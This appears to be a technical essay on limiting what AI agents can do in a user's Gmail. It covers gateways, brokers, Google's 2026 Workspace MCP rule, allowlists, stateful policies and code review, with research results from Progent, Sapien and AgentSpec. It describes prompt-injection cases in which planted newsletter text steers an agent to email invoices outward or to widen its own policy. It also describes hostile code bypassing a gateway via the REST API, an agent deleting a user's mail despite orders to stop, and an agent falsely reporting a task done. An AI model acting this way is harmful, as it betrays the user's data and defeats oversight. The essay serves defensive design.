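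A gateway can allow or block each call that reaches it. Google Cloud's new Agent Gateway, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, verifies an agent's identity against a registry, applies the company's access policies, blocks outbound connections that no rule permits, and screens requests for prompt injection. Blocking other connections makes the other checks dependable, because an agent with a second route could bypass them. A broker adds another safeguard, because a request that bypasses it reaches Gmail without a token and fails.

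Only a check on the provider's server covers every request to the account, including those made with a stolen token. The server also has information that isn't available elsewhere, such as whether a recipient belongs to the user's company. But it has no information about what the user wanted, so if the colleague's address and the stranger's are both outside the company, it can't identify which email the user requested.

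### How much each placement covers

Vendors of these checks rarely publish how many of an agent's actions the checks inspect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a method for working this out. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer or a network, and eight placements for a check, ranging from no check through gateways and the harness to the kernel. For each combination, it determines whether the check would inspect the action, miss it, or never receive it because something else had already blocked it.

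Their tool tests such predictions in two stages. It first analyses a check's source code to predict which paths the check covers. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions on a real installation and compares the check's records with what a separate sensor recorded in the kernel. An action that appears only in the sensor's record got past the check. The researchers ran these tests with two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw (the assistant that deleted Yue's mail), and with real products, including Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway.

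None of the eight placements covers all 15 paths, and those that cover more provide less information about the activity they observe. A gateway can read the full contents of a request but inspects only the traffic routed through it. A check in the kernel observes almost everything the agent's processes do, but its records lack the contents and include activity from unrelated programs. For the newsletter task, a kernel check could record that the program had opened a connection to Gmail, but not whether it then archived a newsletter or sent out an invoice, so it couldn't enforce a limit on either action.

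The measurements support this conclusion less broadly than the table of 15 paths suggests, because the test actions covered only four of them. On those four, the results matched the predictions with both harnesses. The predictions for the other 11 are based on how the systems work and are plausible but untested. The researchers also drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's, so it may be incomplete. Still, comparing a product's log with an independent record is a much better basis for claiming coverage than the log alone.

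A mail broker in a closed sandbox needs less breadth because the sandbox blocks the other routes, leaving only a few kinds of request for the broker to interpret.

### Google's rule for Workspace agents

In November 2026 Google began moving agents towards its own check. It had opened a server for its Workspace services to developers as a preview on 1 May (Google, 2026). The server uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard that lets agents call a server's tools. On 24 November Google released the finished version with new terms for agents.

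Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) introduces two managed routes to Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace services. Agents that run in the cloud or on the web connect to MCP servers that Google hosts. Agents on a developer's machine, in a virtual machine or in a container can use an official command-line tool, the Workspace CLI. Google contrasts both routes with its older REST APIs, to which programs send individual web requests. It considers those APIs suited to apps that behave predictably.

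The other post, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, is by Thota and Calder (2026), who lead engineering at Workspace and Google Cloud, and it covers both divisions. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* quotes their main argument: "Policy checks, data boundaries, and human confirmation have to live in the request path". This is close to Anderson's first requirement. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a related remark from Google's announcement, that the REST APIs date from a time when a valid token "implied user intent". A token never proved intent, but the assumption was safer when a person had clicked a button in an app just before each request.

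The obligation is in a new addendum to Google's terms for developers. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes the requirement that a tool "use a Google MCP" if it is an AI agent or if an agent drives it. The rule applies from 1 February 2027. The addendum also forbids disguising an agent to avoid the rule, and Google may cut off the tool or suspend the developer's account for a breach. The quoted sentence doesn't mention the command-line tool, although Google's post presents it as an equal alternative to MCP and Help Net Security reports that either one satisfies the terms. Developers who rely on the command-line tool therefore have reason to check how the addendum defines "Google MCP".

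Press reports differ on what happens to an agent that keeps calling the REST APIs after that date. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the new routes will replace them for agents. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) describes technical restrictions on direct access. The most specific accounts, by Smith and by Gerke in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, say that the calls will still work, but only within the quotas of Google's free Standard tier, even if the developer pays for more. Smith links this to Google's page on usage tiers. Most likely, the terms forbid direct calls but the servers only limit them, which would make the accounts consistent.

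Limiting the number of requests would hardly affect the newsletter agent. According to Gerke, Google says more than 99% of active developers fall within the free quotas today. A program can archive the whole mailbox in a dozen REST requests, so such a limit protects Google's servers far better than it protects one user's mail.

The MCP servers would constrain the agent much more. According to Smith, the Gmail server can search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash. It can't send, reply or forward because Google reserves those tools for partners, though it hasn't explained who qualifies. The agent would have to leave its summary as a draft for the user to send, and steered code could not email the invoices through this server. Anthropic's connector for Claude can send mail, so the protection depends on whose agent the user runs. For agents that can send,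 Help Net Security reports that the servers and the command-line tool require the user's confirmation before sensitive operations.

The MCP servers also limit requests, and Gerke gives the free-tier quota as 5,000 a day for each project and service. If reading each message took one request, a program that opened all 12,000 messages would need three days. Playtech.ro's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* adds that some operations count as several requests. From 1 April 2027, Google will charge developers on the higher tier for every request to the Gmail, Drive and Calendar servers.

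The charges have led some observers to doubt that the rule is about safety. Parekh (2026), in *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, puts the price at $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests and interprets the charges as an opening bid in a negotiation over who pays whom for access to users. When Google explained the usage tiers in May, it cited both reliable growth for large applications and protection against abuse and "unintended large-scale data egress". At Parekh's prices, reading the 12,000 messages one by one would cost at most six dollars, so the charges matter to companies with many users but barely to a single user. Google could well have both motives, and the commercial one doesn't weaken the checks on its servers.

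The addendum also restricts what developers do with the data afterwards. They may process it only for tasks the user has authorised, must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Help Net Security reports a 30-day limit on keeping material such as memory indexes and user profiles. Unlike scopes, these rules rely on developers' compliance, because no server can enforce them once the data has left Google.

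Google plans to let administrators and users block outside agents from particular emails, files and folders, according to Help Net Security and Mynavi News, neither of which gives a date. No Gmail scope can do this. If a user could block an agent from every password-reset message, even hostile code inside the agent could not read one through Google's interfaces.

### Telling an agent from an ordinary program

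Google's rule applies only to agents, so Google has to know which programs are agents. It can't tell from a single request, because the newsletter program lists messages and changes labels, and so does a mail-sorting script a person wrote ten years ago. It can't tell from the pace of requests either, since a nightly backup sends them as fast as any agent.

Google therefore begins by having developers declare their agents. Smith reports a new checkbox on the page where developers register a client ID, and Help Net Security adds that outside agents must have separate client IDs from conventional apps. The MCP servers reject clients that are not registered as agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This keeps ordinary apps from using the agents' route, but it doesn't detect an agent whose developer left the box unchecked. Google can look for suspicious patterns and threaten suspension, though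 the threat should work better on companies with a business to lose than on individuals running scripts at home.

Ordinary programs may still use the REST APIs, but generated code makes it hard to distinguish them from agents. Smith reports that Google exempts a deterministic script with its own client ID. Suppose an agent writes the twenty lines for the newsletters, and the user reads them, saves them and schedules them to run every Sunday. The saved script seems exempt because no model is involved when it runs. If the harness runs the same lines during a conversation, the rule applies because an agent is driving them, even though their requests to Gmail would be identical.

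A program can't easily register a new OAuth client in the middle of a task. API Evangelist (2026) complains that Google has no public interface for creating one, so a person has to do it by hand in the console. As a result, the label on a client ID normally reflects a human decision. But API Evangelist also describes how a program can create a service account, the identity Google provides for software rather than people, and obtain its key without human involvement. An engineer should therefore keep any credential that can create service accounts away from generated code.

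Even for an honestly declared agent, Google's new checks don't meet Anderson's first requirement as long as the REST APIs accept the agent's token. Mistaken code that follows the developer's instructions will use the MCP server and be checked there, but steered or hostile code that can reach the token could call the REST API instead. Google would count those requests against the lower quota and could later punish the developer, but by then the invoices would be gone. Google could close this gap by refusing REST requests from every client ID labeled as an agent. Until then, the agent's developer has to close it by keeping the token with a broker that calls only the MCP server.

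The command-line tool needs particular care for the same reason. Google offers it for use inside containers and sandboxes, where generated code also runs. If the tool stores its credentials there, hostile code can access them and can interfere with any confirmation the tool handles locally. A check on Google's servers would not have this weakness.

### Microsoft's tooling gateway

Microsoft has a comparable check in Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Agent 365 routes registered tool servers through a tooling gateway, which applies the company's policy each time an agent calls a tool. Microsoft also gives agents their own kind of identity in Entra, its directory of users and apps, so an administrator can tell them apart from people and conventional software.

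Google's approach differs by combining the managed route with a contractual duty to use it. The tooling gateway covers the tool servers a company has registered. A program with its own token for Microsoft Graph can call Graph without going through those servers, and Graph then checks the token's permissions but not the gateway's policy. Graph limits the rate of requests, but Playtech.ro, citing Business Insider, notes that Microsoft has no equivalent of the pricing system for agents that Google announced.

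The remedy also differs somewhat because Microsoft has a separate permission for sending. A company can withhold Mail.Send from the agent's token and let a registered tool server send the summary under the gateway's policy. If steered code then called Graph directly, it could not send the invoices from the mailbox.

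## Writing the wrapper and its allowlist

A broker can enforce only the rules someone has written for it. In the newsletter task, those rules allow a handful of operations. The program calls these operations through the wrapper, a thin library inside the sandbox. The broker runs outside the sandbox and refuses any request that doesn't match an allowed operation.

### From the request to a list of operations

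The engineer can start from the steps the request requires. A program has to find old messages, see who sent them, archive them, write the summary and send it. Each step becomes one operation.

| Operation | What the program supplies | What the broker fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A sender (optional) and a page number | Only messages more than six months old |
| Read headers | Message IDs | Only sender, date, subject and unsubscribe link, for the same old messages |
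| Archive a batch | Message IDs | The change itself, which is to remove the Inbox label |
| Create a draft | A subject and text | The recipient, a limit of 2,000 characters, no attachments, five drafts per task |
| Send the draft | The draft's ID | The recipient again, and one email per task |

The last column matters as much as the list. Gmail changes labels through one general request, and it treats the trash and the spam folder as labels. A function that passed on whatever labels the program chose would allow trashing as well as archiving, so the archive operation takes only message IDs. The search accepts a sender but no search words, because Gmail also searches the text of messages and a program could work out what a message contains by trying one phrase after another.

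The list leaves out permanent deletion, forwarding rules and file sharing because no step needs them. The gmail.modify scope already excludes all three, but the list should too, in case someone later gives the broker a broader token.

Google's coming rule for Workspace agents will require most engineers to drop the send operation and leave sending to the user. Smith reports that the Gmail MCP server also can't change an existing draft.

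Narrow functions make the rules possible. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a function that sends money, which takes a recipient and an amount, with one that runs any Python program. A rule can limit the recipient and the amount, but judging the Python program requires analysing it. When they tested their system, they switched off the tool that ran arbitrary Python. AI-written code is also an arbitrary program, and the wrapper helps by breaking its effects into calls whose arguments a rule can check.

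### Why the list should name what it permits

An allowlist's opposite is a denylist, which names what it forbids and permits everything else. The two differ most when the service changes, as illustrated by gws, a command-line tool that Google published in March 2026. Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents* reported that gws had no fixed set of commands. Each time it ran, it built its commands from Google's Discovery Service, a live description of the company's programming interfaces. New operations therefore reached the tool without a new release, as InfoQ (2026) also reported in June.

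PolicyLayer's *Google Workspace Gmail (gws CLI)*, a catalogue entry by a company that sells gateways for agents, counts 79 Gmail operations in the tool and classes 12 as destructive and another 37 as able to change something. Suppose an engineer puts the 12 on a denylist, and Google then adds an operation that exports a whole mailbox to a shared folder. The new operation isn't on the list, so the program can use it on the day it appears, possibly before the engineer has heard of it. This is called failing open. An allowlist fails closed, because it blocks the new operation until someone decides to add it.

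PolicyLayer's recommended rules begin by denying destructive operations by name. Newly added destructive operations will get past such a list unless the gateway also refuses everything the rules don't mention. Hardy saw the same weakness in protecting the billing file by name.

Failing closed can block actions that a task needs. Nylas points out that a fixed list of recipients would badly limit a sales agent that has to email any prospect, and suggests relying on volume limits and human approval there instead. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, a model wrote an allowlist for an agent that had to carry out an emailed to-do list. The allowlist left out sending email because the user hadn't asked for any, but the to-do list required a reply, so the agent failed the task.

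An allowlist of operations can also fail open by leaving their arguments unrestricted. In Sapien, a policy doesn't restrict any argument it doesn't mention. A model writing one such policy got a parameter's name wrong, so the restriction applied to nothing and the real parameter accepted any value. The broker avoids this by rejecting requests with unknown or missing fields. It should also build the request to Gmail itself instead of forwarding the program's version, so that an optional field Google adds later can't reach Gmail unchecked.

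### The checks in order

The two operations that change something outside the drafts folder can share one guarded function in the broker:

```
BATCH = { archive: 200,  send: 1 }
TOTAL = { archive: 2000, send: 1 }

guarded(op, ids):
  1 types       refuse unless op is "archive" or "send"
                and ids is a list of strings
  2 recipient   if op is "send": refuse unless the draft's To, Cc
                and Bcc fields hold only the colleague's address
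  3 date range  if op is "archive": refuse unless Gmail received
                every message more than six months ago
  4 batch size  refuse if ids has more than BATCH[op] entries
  5 total       refuse if done[op] and ids together have more
                than TOTAL[op] different entries
  6 dry run     if dry_run: log op and ids, then return
  7 repeats     drop from ids whatever done[op] already holds;
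                return if nothing is left
  add ids to done[op], then call Gmail
```

The recipient check covers all three address fields because a Bcc copy is invisible to the other recipients. Nylas publishes a similar function that also checks all three, but by default it compares only the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. A domain check would let the summary go to anyone at the colleague's company. Nylas's alternative, a list of full addresses, suits this task better.

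The date comes from Gmail's record of when it received the message, because the program could misreport the date and a newsletter's sender can write any date in the message's header.

A dry run shows what the program would do without doing it. Nylas advises developers to log at least 14 days of dry runs and check every recipient by hand before letting an agent send real email. That makes sense for an agent that runs every night. For a single cleanup, one dry run that lists the 1,800 messages is probably enough.

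The last check keeps retries from sending the same email twice. If the connection drops after Gmail sends the email but before the program receives confirmation, the program may try again and the colleague gets two copies. The function therefore records the draft's ID before it calls Gmail. A failure between those two steps leaves the email unsent, but this is better than sending a duplicate that can't be taken back, because the user can still send the email later.

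Nylas uses a different method. Each request carries a unique key, and if a key is repeated within an hour, the server returns the stored result. But the sample code creates a new random key every time the function runs, so if generated code called the function twice, both emails would go out.

The broker should handle one request at a time. Otherwise, two batches arriving together could each pass the check on the total before either was counted towards it.

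### The most damage within the limits

Archiving all 1,800 newsletters takes nine batches of 200. The total limit of 2,000 leaves room for a tenth batch in case the user slightly underestimated the number of newsletters.

The mistaken program selected messages by their unsubscribe links and matched 2,400, including tomorrow's boarding pass. The date check refuses the whole batch containing the boarding pass, and the refusal alerts the agent that something is wrong. If all 2,400 messages had been old, ten batches would have gone through and the eleventh would have failed. Only 1,800 of the matches are newsletters, so between 200 and 600 of the archived messages would be notices from airlines and banks. The user could restore these notices from the broker's list.

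A hostile program can archive any 2,000 old messages, a sixth of the mailbox. It can also read the headers of all the old messages, leave a few drafts and send the colleague one email of up to 2,000 characters. It can't put anything in the trash or write to a stranger. The length limit matters because 2,000 characters hold perhaps 30 subject lines, while an email without a limit could list every old message in the mailbox. The engineer could tighten the rules by making the wrapper refuse to archive messages that lack an unsubscribe link, which would protect most personal mail but not the bank's notices.

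The batch size limits the damage only when combined with a minimum delay between batches, because ten batches can otherwise finish within seconds. At one batch a minute, the task takes about nine minutes. In the three minutes that Yue spent typing orders to stop, a program would archive roughly 600 messages instead of the whole allowance.

These figures all assume that the count survives when the program ends. If it restarted at zero with each new program, six programs could archive 12,000 messages. The broker therefore has to keep one count per user request, in permanent storage. Nylas's sample keeps its count of sent emails in process memory, so a restart clears it.

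### Rules that need a memory

The first four checks use only the current call and facts the broker can get from Gmail. The checks on the total and on repeats are stateful, meaning they also need a record of earlier calls.

Counting is the simplest use of memory, but it doesn't catch every harm that builds up over several calls. Suppose a hostile program reads the headers of the user's old emails with a clinic and a recruiter, writes them into the draft and sends it. The wrapper allows reading old headers and creating drafts, and the email goes to the right colleague, but it tells that colleague about the clinic and the recruiter.

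A stateful rule could require that the draft mention only senders whose messages the program has archived during this task. This would stop a buggy program that included the wrong senders, but a hostile program could get around the rule by archiving the clinic's messages first. To prevent that, the broker would need to track where each piece of text came from and where it may go.

*Sapien* describes a language for rules of this kind. A policy in it is a pattern of permitted call sequences, and each new call must continue the pattern. For the newsletters, the pattern could be:

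```
(search + read_headers + archive)* . create_draft . send_draft
```

The plus sign means "either", the star means "any number of times" and the dot means "followed by". Once the program has created the draft, it can't search again. A policy can also store the result of a call and compare later calls with it. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. An allowlist would have to permit both listing transactions and sending money, which would let the agent pay any sum to anyone. A stateful policy can require the recipient and amount to match a transaction the agent has just read.

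Other researchers have built rules on the same idea. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a server on a particular list and hasn't rewritten it since. A rule that checked only the upload would miss this, because the copy can have any name. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can follow a chain of causes, even from one agent to another.

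### Who writes the rules

The agent's developer knows what each function does but not what the user will ask for, and an administrator knows what the company forbids. The newsletters and the colleague appear only in the user's request, which is itself incomplete. The user asked for "old" newsletters, and the six-month cutoff is someone's guess at what "old" means.

Rules can come from all three, in layers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations, developers and users write fixed policies, ranked by authority, while a language model writes the policy for each task. The software checks the fixed policies first, so if an administrator forbids sharing files, the model's policy can't allow it. An administrator's permissions also take precedence, so if they cover sending email in general, the policy for the newsletter task can't narrow that to one colleague. The fixed layers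 should therefore permit very little.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules written by people. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so the rules work as a denylist unless someone adds one that stops every action not on an allowlist.

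To test the rules, the researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Their results add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333. The researchers, acting as the user, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. Of the 89 programs that the rules didn't flag, 58 were in two categories where the code turned out not to contain the intended fault. Without those, the rules caught 333 of 364, or 91%, consistent with the "over 90%" that the researchers report. A careful human made the final decision to stop each program, so the software alone would not have achieved this result.

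Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the coding agent, although waiting for the user's answer can take much longer. Wang, Poskitt and Sun measured the effect on ordinary tasks with a different agent, which controls a household robot. With rules in place, the robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

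Other studies suggest that rules need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small Python checks on arguments and database records can raise task success, because some forbidden actions would also have made the task impossible to complete. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with five sizes of the Qwen model. Each agent made at least 33 forbidden calls without the policy check and none with it. Task success did not change significantly as long as the agent was told which rule it had broken. This explanation raised task success for four of the five models compared with a bare refusal. A wrapper should therefore return "this batch has 240 messages and the limit is 200" and not just "refused".

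### Rules written by a model

Progent has a language model write the policy, because a user who wants their mailbox tidied won't write one and a developer can't write one for every request in advance. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as requiring the recipient to be a certain address. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. Ordinary code applies the rules, so the model doesn't decide whether individual calls are allowed.

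The policy may have to change during the task. For example, if the user gave only the colleague's first name, the policy can't contain the address until the agent has looked it up. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy needs an update, without seeing what the tool returned. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it has decided that an update is needed.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If the new policy allows nothing new, the software adopts it at once. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval.

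Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The first policy, written from the user's request alone, already cut the share to 2.5%. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

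The 1.0% is a conservative figure in one respect, because the software approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. With a human reviewing the policies, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who understands security. The 39.9% comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any policy and 0.5% with one, so newer models leave less for Progent to prevent. The researchers give no figures for the added time or expense, but the method needs at least one extra model call after every tool call.

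AgentSpec also tested rules written by a model, OpenAI's o1. The model's rules for the coding agent caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of its rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule meant to protect important system files covered little beyond the files in the examples the model had seen. For the robot, the model turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering the plants.

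Sapien, the most thoroughly tested of the 2026 successors, also has a model write the policy, but in its stateful language. Tiffany and colleagues used a stricter test than Shi and colleagues. They assumed an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with an agent under no policy and with one under a model-written allowlist of tools. They ran the tests on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

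| | No policy | Allowlist of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo (four models) | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The allowlist does much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. The newsletter task is similar, since the program must be able to send email and the danger is in who receives it and what it says. A list of tool names would therefore do little to protect this user, and most of the protection has to come from rules about arguments and earlier calls.

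Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Depending on the model, agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two actions per task, and the agent usually found a permitted alternative on its next attempt. AgentDojo's tasks offered fewer alternatives, and agents failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien blocked an action. Some of the policies for these tasks were wrong because the model had to guess what the data would look like. For example, one policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

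The main drawback is the time needed to write the policy, which averaged 148 seconds for a Toolathlon task. That is tolerable for a cleanup that would take an afternoon by hand, but too long if the user only wants to archive one message.

### When planted text reaches the policy

Suppose the model wrote the newsletter policy after reading some of the mailbox, including a newsletter with an instruction to also send all mailbox summaries to an outside accounts address. If the model adds that address to the permitted recipients, the broker will correctly check every email against a list that the attacker helped to write, so it won't block emails to that address.

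*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose updates draw on tool results that an attacker may have influenced. The solver largely resolves the problem if someone reviews each expansion, since the outside address would be a new permission, but not if the software approves expansions automatically. Shi and colleagues tested the solver with automatic approval against planted text that targeted the policy itself, such as an instruction to allow all tools, and found that the text raised attack success only slightly. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the model recognizing the text as an attack.

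Tiffany and colleagues avoid the problem in most tasks by writing the policy before the agent reads anything. Their policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. This approach works for the newsletter request if the user gives the colleague's full address. If the user writes only "Bob" and the mailbox contains two Bobs, a policy written in advance may permit both, and one of them could be the attacker.

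An attacker could also use the documentation to influence the model that writes the policy. Jin and colleagues list hidden instructions in a tool's description among the threats to an agent. If the tools come from an unfamiliar MCP server, whoever runs that server has written part of what the policy-writing model reads. The wrapper's five operations don't have this problem because the engineer wrote their descriptions.

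Some requests make isolation impossible, such as asking the agent to archive whatever the latest email from the IT department lists as obsolete. The rules have to come from that email, so anyone who can forge or edit it can set them. Sapien waits to write that part of the policy until the agent has fetched the named source, then treats the text as if the user had typed it. This keeps all other emails from influencing the rules. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues counted a policy written from an attacker's text as permitting everything.

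*ActPlane* (2026) proposes that agents write their own policies, because they know the project, and that the operating system enforce them. Kernel enforcement makes the rules hard to bypass but doesn't ensure that they are right. If an agent reads text planted by an attacker before writing its rules, those rules could allow what the attacker wants. It is safest to set the rules before the agent opens the mailbox and to require the user's approval for any later expansion.

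### What a correct check guarantees

If every call passes through the check, and the check refuses everything outside the list, only listed calls can run. This holds whether the code is mistaken, steered or hostile, because it doesn't depend on the code's purpose.

Both conditions can fail. The first depends on the sandbox and on where the token is, and the second depends on the broker's code and on Gmail working as documented. A proof can show only that the broker's code matches the written policy. Sankar and colleagues found no forbidden calls in their tests, but that result has the same limit because the policy defined which calls were forbidden.

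The allowlist doesn't guarantee that the calls it permits serve the user. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent itself produced. In one Toolathlon task, an agent summarizes interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent writes to the correct file, as the policy requires, but gives a false verdict on the candidate. Similarly, a hostile newsletter program could archive 1,800 old bank notices, leave every newsletter in the inbox and email the colleague that the job was done, without making any call that the broker should refuse.

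## Reviewing generated code before it runs

A harness can catch some of the errors that a broker's rules permit by having the program reviewed before it starts. Suppose the agent writes this script for the newsletter task:

```
SIX_MONTHS = 180 * 24 * 60 * 60
for m in mail.search():
    if m.unsubscribe_link and clock() - m.received > SIX_MONTHS:
        mail.archive(m.id)
```

SIX_MONTHS is 15,552,000, the number of seconds in 180 days, but in this wrapper both clock() and m.received count milliseconds, so the script's cutoff is only about four hours and twenty minutes. The script therefore archives every message older than that with an unsubscribe link, including the boarding pass for tomorrow's flight. A broker with a date check would refuse to archive the recent messages, but without such a broker, only a review can stop the script.

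### What each kind of review reads

Pattern rules compare the text of a command or program with a list of known dangerous forms, such as a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a reviewer that has 170 such rules and rewrites disguised commands into plain form before comparing them. Rules like these would not flag the newsletter script, because it deletes nothing and contacts no outside address. A rule against archiving in a loop would flag it, but would also flag the correct script, which differs only by a factor of 1,000 in the first line.

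Static analysis examines a program's structure without running the program. The analyser breaks the code into a tree of statements, identifies which functions each statement can call, and follows values from where the program obtains them to where it uses them. Here it can show that the script calls only the search and archive functions, so the script can't email anyone's invoices. But the structure doesn't show that 15,552,000 is the wrong number. If an engineer attached units to times and durations, the analyser could catch the error by rejecting a comparison between milliseconds and seconds.

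A model judge is a second language model that receives the user's request along with the code and decides whether they match. It is the only one of these reviewers that considers the word "old" in the request. The script looks correct without the wrapper's documentation, which gives the units, so the judge would also need that documentation to catch the date error.

A judge may also let the script through because it is designed to catch more serious actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge in the company's coding agent targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Archiving messages within the user's own mailbox does not fit any of these descriptions.

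Code steered by a planted instruction is often easier to catch than the date error. If the instruction gets the agent to add a line that emails the invoices, a static analyser can report the extra call, and a model judge can flag it as something the user didn't request. Hostile code is harder to catch because its author can write it to look harmless.

### Why no reviewer is always right

An ideal reviewer would catch every harmful program and never flag a harmless one. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that this is impossible for arbitrary programs. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every program, unless the answer is always the same. The theorem applies to a program's behaviour rather than its text, so a reviewer can easily check whether a script contains the word "send", but can't always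 determine whether the script will ever send the invoices.

No reviewer can determine, for every program, whether it will email the invoices. A script can run any program that has nothing to do with email, then email the invoices once that program finishes. The script sends them only if the program finishes, so a perfect reviewer's verdict on the script would reveal whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

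A real reviewer therefore has to miss some harmful programs, flag some harmless ones or leave some undecided, and an engineer can choose which of these to accept. An analyser that refuses everything it can't prove safe catches every harmful program but also refuses some harmless ones, while one that refuses only what it can prove harmful raises no false alarms but misses some harmful programs. The theorem still applies when a more capable model is the judge, because a model is also a procedure.

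The theorem doesn't establish how often a reviewer will be wrong. Most scripts for tidying a mailbox are short and ordinary, and a good analyser can handle nearly all of them. The theorem matters more for hostile code, because an attacker can look for a program that the reviewer gets wrong.

### A smaller language

Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, as Python can. An engineer can avoid the problem by having the agent write in a much smaller language. In such a language, the newsletter script might be a single line:

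```
archive where has_unsubscribe_link and age > 6 months
```

If the language has a fixed set of fields and actions, and no way to load or build more code, a checker can list everything a program could do. This program can only archive messages, each at most once. The language also requires a unit after every duration, so the agent can't mix up seconds and milliseconds. It could still write the wrong duration, such as "6 hours", but a user would probably notice.

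Linux uses the same approach for eBPF programs, which are restricted programs that run inside the kernel. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. The kernel rejects any program it can't verify, including some harmless ones.

The one-line language can't do some tasks, such as writing the summary for the colleague or recognising a newsletter that lacks an unsubscribe link. A compromise is a subset of Python in which a program can't import libraries or run text as code, and has to call each wrapper function by name. A checker can then list every function the program might call, even though the conditions around those calls can be complicated. The checker should use an allowlist of constructs, because Python's own restricted mode failed by removing dangerous features from the full language one by one.

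### Effects that depend on data

A complete list of calls still doesn't show which messages a script will archive. Suppose the script reads its list of newsletter senders from a file in the user's Drive. The reviewer sees an instruction to archive everything from those senders, but the senders' names aren't in the code. If someone adds the bank's address to the file after the review, the approved script will archive the bank's messages.

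*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that deletes a software project's old build files and rebuilds the project. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so in one project it deletes only the build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

The Caper system runs a command in a sandbox before judging it. It saves a copy of the sandbox's state, runs the command with the network off, and records changed files, attempted connections and output. It condenses this record into a report, typically about one kilobyte, which a model judge compares with the user's task. If the judge approves, the harness keeps the result; otherwise, the harness restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

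This works for files in a sandbox but not for a mailbox because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, restoring the sandbox can't undo changes to a remote service. The broker's dry run can serve a similar purpose because the script searches the real mailbox. For the faulty script, the log would include messages from that morning, so a reviewer could spot the error without knowing about milliseconds.

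A dry run shows what the script did once, and a second run could differ because new mail has arrived or hostile code has detected the test. To avoid both problems, the broker itself can archive the messages on the reviewed list instead of running the script again.

### Google's Policy Guardian

In November 2026, Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* described how the company reviews the code its Gemini agent writes. In Google's example, a user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini looks through the utility's website and past statements in the user's email, then writes scripts to compare the household's usage with hourly prices. It finds that the heat pump has been running when electricity is most expensive.

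The scripts run in small virtual machines. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages for planted instructions before the material reaches the part of Gemini that plans its steps. Further model-level checks look for signs of prompt injection as Gemini reads it. Because no detector catches every attempt, fixed rules outside the model also limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

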